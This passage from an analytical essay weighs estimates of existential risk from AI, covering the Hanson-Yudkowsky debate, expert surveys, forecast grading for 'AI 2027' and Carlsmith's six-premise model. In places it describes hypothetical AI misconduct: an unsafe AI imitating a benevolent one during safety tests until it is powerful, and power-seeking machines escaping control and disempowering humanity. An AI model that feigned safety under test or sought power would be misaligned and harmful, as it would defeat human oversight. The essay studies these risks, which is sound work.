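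Observing a machine's behavior may help less. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. If dangerous machines pass a safety test 95% of the time and safe ones 99%, a pass should lower a 50% probability of danger only to 49%, whereas a failure should raise it to 83%. But if a failure would be evidence of danger, a pass must be at least slight evidence of safety.

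### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what counts as evidence

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog about how suddenly machine intelligence might grow and whether a single AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Since nobody had seen a machine improve itself in this way, much of the debate was about which past events to learn from.

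Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring what seems special about it. The method has worked well on ordinary projects. In one study, students took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. Their predictions would probably have been more accurate if they had asked how long earlier students had taken.

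Hanson chose as his reference class the rare moments when growth became much faster. He counted about four: the arrival of animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans two million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He concluded that another was perhaps overdue, that the change would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. He imagined an economy of software copies of human brains, in which anyone with a computer could add another skilled worker.

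The outside view made Hanson sceptical that one machine would take over, but he still forecast much faster economic growth. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, whereas the present one takes roughly fifteen years to double.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason from the causes of growth, because a trend is reliable only while its causes stay the same. He cited the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of his own profession. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but when the Federal Reserve tried to exploit this, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted.

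In Yudkowsky's example, human engineers, whose brains do not get faster, double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in the fastest version of Good's explosion, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He thought this showed that progress would speed up and that anyone who simply extended the old trend would miss the change, though he didn't believe the result literally. He also expected better-designed minds to matter far more than extra copies, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work.

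Hanson replied that theories are far too easy to invent, and that people should first test them on familiar matters. He wrote, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Yudkowsky objected that people taking the outside view can choose whichever reference class suits them, such as the invention of farming, the origin of life or the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012.

Both criticisms are fair. Four transitions are a very small sample, and Hanson had to decide what they had in common before he could count them. Yudkowsky had a plausible mechanism but no measurements, and he conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

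In 2013 he illustrated what was missing with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. Below one, the reaction would die out. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because some of the neutrons were delayed. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knew the equivalent number for a machine that improves itself, so people could not tell whether improvements would die out, build up gradually or explode.

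Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a formal model and test it against history. For instance, someone who thinks extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns should have to explain why computer chips improved exponentially for decades. Such tests could rule out some of the models, though they would not produce a date.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate can also go wrong because the argument behind it is unsound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a formula for this, with the safety of particle colliders as their main example. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen in two ways, either with A true or with A false, and these can't both occur. So P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) means the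 probability of X if A is true. Doing the same for the second term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's own figure. A more reassuring calculation would hardly help, since the total would still be about one in a million even if the argument put the risk at zero. Someone who wants a lower figure has to check the argument more carefully or find a second, independent one.

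The result also depends on the risk if the argument is flawed, and that risk is usually a guess. If it is one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008. He was sure that experts who give an event a one-in-a-million probability are wrong more than one time in a million, but he added that lottery companies rely on even smaller probabilities and do not go broke. The chance of a flaw therefore depends on the kind of argument, and the mathematics of lotteries has had far more testing than any theory about superintelligence.

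The formula also applies to confident predictions of doom. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes doom 95% probable, and a reader would put the risk at 5% without it. If the reader thinks the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, the overall risk is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 41%. With a 10% chance, it is 14%.

A small doubt has much less effect here than it did on the one-in-a-billion estimate. If the argument for doom has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total is still about 94.9%. To lower a prediction of doom by much, a reader needs both substantial doubt about the argument and a low estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Substantial doubt is reasonable when nobody has been able to test the main steps. The low estimate is harder to justify, because a flaw in one argument for doom does not make machines safe, and another argument might still be right.

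### *Superintelligence* and its admitted mistakes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought most of these arguments together. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* called it the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI and recommended it without endorsing everything in it. According to Brundage, Bostrom wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes. He still thought his view was better than what he called the "null hypothesis", that people could safely ignore superintelligence for the time being.

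He was just as careful about dates. He thought human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. It might then lead fairly soon to superintelligence, with results that could range from extremely good to human extinction. He concluded only that the topic was "worth a closer look".

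That conclusion needs little confidence in the argument, as does Bostrom's 2002 remark that even a 1% risk deserved serious attention. Elsewhere, though, he called guiding AI towards a good outcome the "essential task of our age", which requires much more confidence. His general admission of error does not help a reader decide between the two positions, because he gave no probability that the central argument was sound and in the preface he could not identify the mistakes. Brundage accepted that an intelligence explosion was worth studying, but would not commit to the view that it was the essential task.

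Much of the dispute was about speed. Bostrom described the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine supplied most of the effort itself, growth could become very rapid. Brundage collected three objections to this:

- Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the world.
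- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology, which she used as a measure of effort, strongly affects how fast it improves.
- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that exponentially growing complexity might stop machines from going far beyond humans, as it may have stopped whales with their larger brains.

Bengio added that nobody knew enough to make more than an informed guess. If his objection is right, a superintelligence of any kind is less likely. Hanson's and Grace's objections count mainly against a sudden one, and Bostrom had conceded that growth might be slow.

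### The arguments changed and the concern stayed

Between 2018 and 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford who was concerned about the long-term effects of AI, criticised the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom in talks and interviews. He found central ideas such as "goal" and "intelligence" too imprecise to support the conclusions. He also objected that the arguments tended to describe a machine becoming extremely capable before anyone had got its goals right. He thought developers would probably improve a machine's abilities and its behaviour together, and would notice many problems while the machine was still weak. He doubted that one could infer much about the goals engineers will produce from the fact that most possible goals are harmful. He did not conclude that the danger was negligible, and he still wanted people to work on it.

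In his 2019 essay "A shift in arguments for AI risk", Tom Adamczewski complained that people worried about AI had not properly explained a change in their arguments. The earlier case had relied heavily on a sudden jump in ability, but by then many of them expected gradual progress and gave other reasons for concern, including misuse and competition between developers. Adamczewski thought they had not worked out these newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom had worked out his.

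The formula for model uncertainty shows why an explanation was needed. Suppose somebody put the risk at 30% if the argument from a sudden jump was sound and 5% if it was not, and gave it an even chance of being sound, for a total of 17.5%. If they now give that argument only a 10% chance, the total should drop to 7.5%. They can reasonably stay at 17.5% only if they raise their estimate of the risk if the argument is not sound from 5% to about 16%, and they should be able to say what they learned that justifies the increase.

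In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe with no sudden jump in AI capability. In one version, people train machines to pursue easily measured goals, which gradually replace what people really want until nobody can correct the course. Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" (2020) restated the case for concern about machines that learn their behaviour from training, without relying on an intelligence explosion. Defenders can also point out that the concern was never only about sudden jumps. Wiener's 1960 warning about fast machines with badly stated goals did not depend on one.

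These replies show that there are still reasons for concern without the older argument, but not that the concern should be as strong. If progress is gradual, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes, which should lower the risk unless competition stops them from using that time. Gradual progress also makes the newer arguments easier to check, because machines too weak to cause a catastrophe should already show some of the faults those arguments predict.

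## Expert surveys and the record of predicted dates, 2008 to 2026

Good, Vinge and the respondents to Michie's 1972 poll predicted when very capable machines would arrive. Thousands of AI researchers have since made similar predictions, and by 2026 people could check some shorter-range forecasts of what AI would be able to do.

Most of the researchers' dates come from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had also polled experts, but AI Impacts ran its survey with nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its results show how opinion changed. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the third round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. A fourth followed in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026.

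The best-known question, from AI Impacts, asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the first survey and about 2060 in the second. It dropped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

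If forecasters expect next year's evidence to bring their predicted date nearer, they should move the date now. A run of revisions toward earlier dates therefore suggests that they had been underestimating progress. But there have been only three revisions, and the first moved the date by about a year, so this is weak evidence that the next revision will also be toward an earlier date.

The respondents to the fourth round may not be typical. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. In 2023 most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but nobody can check whether the people who replied were more or less worried than those who didn't. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably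 also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The answers were decades later.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

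An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey did not know why the gap was so large, though they thought that differences in definition and wording might explain some of it. The gap nearly halved between 2022 and 2024, but it is still three times as long as the 18-year wait for machines that can do every task. An accurate report of when AI researchers expect full automation could therefore give 2042, if it quoted the question about tasks, or the end of the century, if it quoted the question about occupations.

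The survey results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three people expect a machine in 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively, the middle answer is 2040 but the average is 2073.

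People also disagree about which event they are predicting. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% (23 people) thought it already existed and another 24.3% (25 people) expected it within two years. Only 20 people said that current methods were enough to reach AGI, so at least three of the 23 who thought it already existed did not say so.

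The Cybernews survey is a small media poll, and its definition of AGI is much easier to meet than "every task". Even given that definition, 3.9% of the researchers thought nobody could ever build AGI, while more than a fifth thought it had already been built.

### A 10% chance of what?

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among 1,321 respondents in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

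The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%. If two or three people in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped back below 10%, perhaps to 5%.

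The low response rate could matter more here than for the dates. Suppose that the people who answered gave an average of 18%, and that those who did not answer would have given 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be only about 6%. (The 5% is invented, and the people who ignored the survey could equally have been more worried than those who answered.)

The 10% is not comparable with Bostrom's 25% for this century or Leslie's 30% for five centuries, because the question had no deadline and their estimates also covered causes other than AI. The question also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describing the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". This is a stronger claim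 than the respondents made, since a person who gives 10% to extinction or disempowerment together may give much less to extinction alone.

Asking a different group of people can change the answer far more than any of this. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI put a similar question to their audience beforehand, the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to hear about the subject, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly. The Cybernews poll is closer to AI Impacts' result. More than four in ten of its respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

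In another study, however, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their primary concern in answer to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because someone can put 10% on a catastrophe and still worry more about something likelier. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that its probability is about 10%, because most of these researchers study how to make AI work and nobody has a record of their accuracy on questions like this.

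### Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet

For a few years, the evidence seemed to show that expertise did not help even with predicting dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, would become 2017. This method makes predictions easy to compare but discards the forecaster's uncertainty.

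Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts perform best on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and a person predicting the first human-level machine has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that takes mainly time and money from work that needs a new idea. Managers can estimate how long the first kind will take fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. An argument that AI will arrive when computers are fast enough, like much of Bostrom's in 1998, works only if no new idea is needed. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

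The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not help in predicting dates. They also found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

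In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. This label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and justified them in different ways. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

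Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups' predictions appear to differ, so the claim that experts and laypeople predict alike does not hold. People working on AGI may have known more than everyone else, or they may have entered the field because they already expected success soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this kind of selection as a reason for caution about expert surveys in general.

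Even without the error, the comparison could not have shown that experts were no more accurate than non-experts. Nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was wrong, whether an expert or a non-expert had chosen it. The similarity between newer predictions and failed ones showed only that people still predicted dates about as far ahead as before.

The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead still holds for everyone except the "others". This is a reason for suspicion, because if forecasters in every decade say "twenty years", most of them must be wrong. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit this pattern well, though, because their median wait started at 45 years and only recently fell to 18.

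The argument about feedback also still holds, because it never depended on the spreadsheet. Old predictions still give little feedback. Scoring one requires knowing what event the forecaster meant, when it should happen by, and how confident the forecaster was. Butler gave no date, Good gave no probability for 1978, and Armstrong and Sotala mention a prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 that readers have to study closely to find out what would count as an Omega point.

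### Forecasts people could score

By the end of 2025 there were better forecasts to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who had predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were fairly new to the field, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of it leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Most of them therefore found the early warnings plausible.

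| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

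They did well on most of the tests, but actual revenue was nearly twice their forecast. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The likelihood ratio between the two groups is close to 1, so a year of impressive progress gives little reason to favour either group's date.

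On three other questions, which dealt more directly with danger, the forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, but the forecasters clearly did worse here than on the tests. Their largest error was on weapons, where they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training.

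More sceptical groups have underestimated the pace of AI progress at least once. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

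Some enthusiasts expected progress much sooner than it came. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims, rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. None did. Unlike Musk, McLau gave a number, so anyone can calculate his Brier score, which was 0.36.

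### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It was a detailed story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Yudkowsky had warned that adding detail makes a story less probable, but the many details in *AI 2027* also let people check it against events long before the end of the story.

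In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. If progress continued at that pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

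One of the worst predictions was for SWE-bench Verified. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The company reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June.

The figure of 0.65 depends on how the group calculated it. The group averaged by category because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have been 0.75, and the median 0.84. For the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, the pace was 1.04 measured against the group's own model but 0.66 measured against a graph it had published, which contained an error. The group was assessing its own predictions, which is a reason for caution, but it chose a method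 that gave a lower score.

They judged that most of the story's descriptive predictions were on pace, and admitted that some had been easy. One passage, about training AI models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it.

### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo's group moved its predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

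Part of the change came from new measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to reach, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. That change reflected his judgement of what the measurements meant, and no measurement could have established the right length. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite length would be enough.

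A larger change came in November. METR had estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, the probability of such a large acceleration by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

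When something happens that a model called very improbable, the model is probably wrong. Suppose that a rival model had given the acceleration a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 10 in the rival's favour. But that holds only if the acceleration really happened, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Suppose that METR would publish such a report 90% of the time if the acceleration was real and 20% of the time if it was not. The report's probability is then 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.23, under the old model, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.48, under the rival. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2. (All of these figures except the 4% are invented.)

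Outsiders could not easily judge how reliable the report was. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" and notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence.

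In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue the opposite. He found that the length of real work tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Real work is messier than METR's test tasks, so his evidence is a good reason not to treat those tests as a direct measure of usefulness. But his data came from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so Naam could still have been right about OpenAI and METR right about Anthropic.

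### From a date to a danger

Someone who gives an 80% chance that the machines will arrive this century, and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if they do, puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%. If Naam turns out to be wrong and the machines arrive in 2027, the certainty of their arrival would raise that estimate only to 12.5%.

The effect on risk over the next few years would be much larger. If the person had given a 10% chance to arrival by 2030, their risk for that period was 1.25%, and becoming certain of arrival by then would raise it to 12.5%. Evidence about dates therefore matters a great deal for deciding how urgently to act, even when it hardly changes the probability that things will eventually go wrong.

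An early date could also raise the 12.5%, because people would have less time to learn how to control the machines. Lifland and colleagues believe this and want a pause, since they think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe. They may be right, but their record of forecasting programming test results and revenue is poor evidence that they are, because those forecasts did not require judging whether a machine would stay under control. *AI 2027* also made claims about control, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

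## Estimates built step by step, 2020 to 2025

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for about ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points in his estimate of total existential risk.

Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that machines had about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. His one in ten estimate of catastrophe therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. Surveys give some support to the one in two figure, but the one in five is Ord's own judgement, and he wrote that everyone agreed the evidence and arguments were "far from watertight".

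Ord also asked readers not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

Ord thought that a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 was not very far from his own estimate of one in ten, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. By Bayes' rule, moving from one in ten to one in 100 takes a likelihood ratio of 11, or three to four independent observations that are each twice as probable if the danger is low. A doctor could get that much evidence from a few blood tests, but in 2020 hardly anyone could name one such observation about superintelligence that both sides would accept.

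### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, tried to show how someone could arrive at a figure like Ord's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers machines that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These machines also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives a probability to each of six premises about what will happen by 2070.

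| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such machines become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Machines that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some machines in use seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
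| 5. This grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them without assuming that they were independent.

He found premise 3 hard to judge. Developers choose AI systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their goals, so he thought it would be very difficult to build one that was safe in every situation. But he also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and thought that training systems against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would be very far from ending human control.

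Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability, so it partly answers Adamczewski's complaint that nobody had worked out the newer arguments in detail. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that will be only weak evidence that 5% was too high, but people can check the first premises much sooner.

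Carlsmith had limited confidence in his total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Unfortunately, his note announcing the change gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premise's probability he had changed or why. The main advantage of splitting an estimate into steps is that other people can see this.

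### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews, including ones by Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Thorstad. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on forecasting, gave the six premises 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. His figures matched Carlsmith's on the first and last premises and were at most double Carlsmith's on the others, but his overall estimate was nearly six times as high.

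The foundation also paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, generalists who had proved accurate on short-range questions, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their overall estimate was 1%. He moved his own estimate a little towards theirs.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than double their answer to Carlsmith's question. Some of the difference must come from the extra 130 years, and some may come from using two steps instead of six.

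### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

A person can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument for it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discussed three ways it could have affected his own estimate.

People may be reluctant to write down very high probabilities. If six steps are each really 99% certain, all six hold with a probability of 94%, but a cautious person who writes 90% each time gets 53%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Anyone judging premise 5 should picture a world where machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite warnings, but it is easy to picture the present world instead. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for example if somebody without any strong incentive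 builds a dangerous machine out of curiosity. Carlsmith accepted this last point, called the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

Lifland had a related complaint that the premises led readers to ask whether a particular machine would take over, when safety requires that nobody release one that could. To use invented figures, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a machine, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A very high probability for premise 4 might then be right, even though it feels overconfident. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but made a similar point about overconfidence.

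Lifland wanted people to estimate the chance of reaching a safe state instead. Carlsmith agreed that it mattered whether humanity could reach a state where nobody would release such a machine, but he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing obedient machines.

Carlsmith argued, in a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that estimating a claim's probability in one go can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. The experiments behind Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed stories support him, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. So one bias pushes a single overall judgement up and another pushes down an estimate made by multiplying many steps, and neither shows which method is more accurate.

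To test for the second bias, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test because he already knew the six-premise answer and tried to keep his figures consistent with it.

A survey by Alex Bates, a health economist, gives better evidence of how splitting the question into steps affects the answer. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk for the chance that AGI would escape control and cause a catastrophe if somebody invented it. They answered both directly and through six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average direct answer was 23.2%, and the product of the average answers to the steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question therefore seems to have lowered the answer by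 a fifth to a quarter. This effect is much smaller than the gap between Carlsmith and Lifland, who used the same six steps. The respondents could see both kinds of question, so some may have adjusted their answers to match.

### How Bates got 1.6%

Bates was writing for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes to anyone who could change its estimates of AI risk. The fund had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI were developed. Bates thought people were multiplying their best guesses and ignoring how uncertain each guess was.

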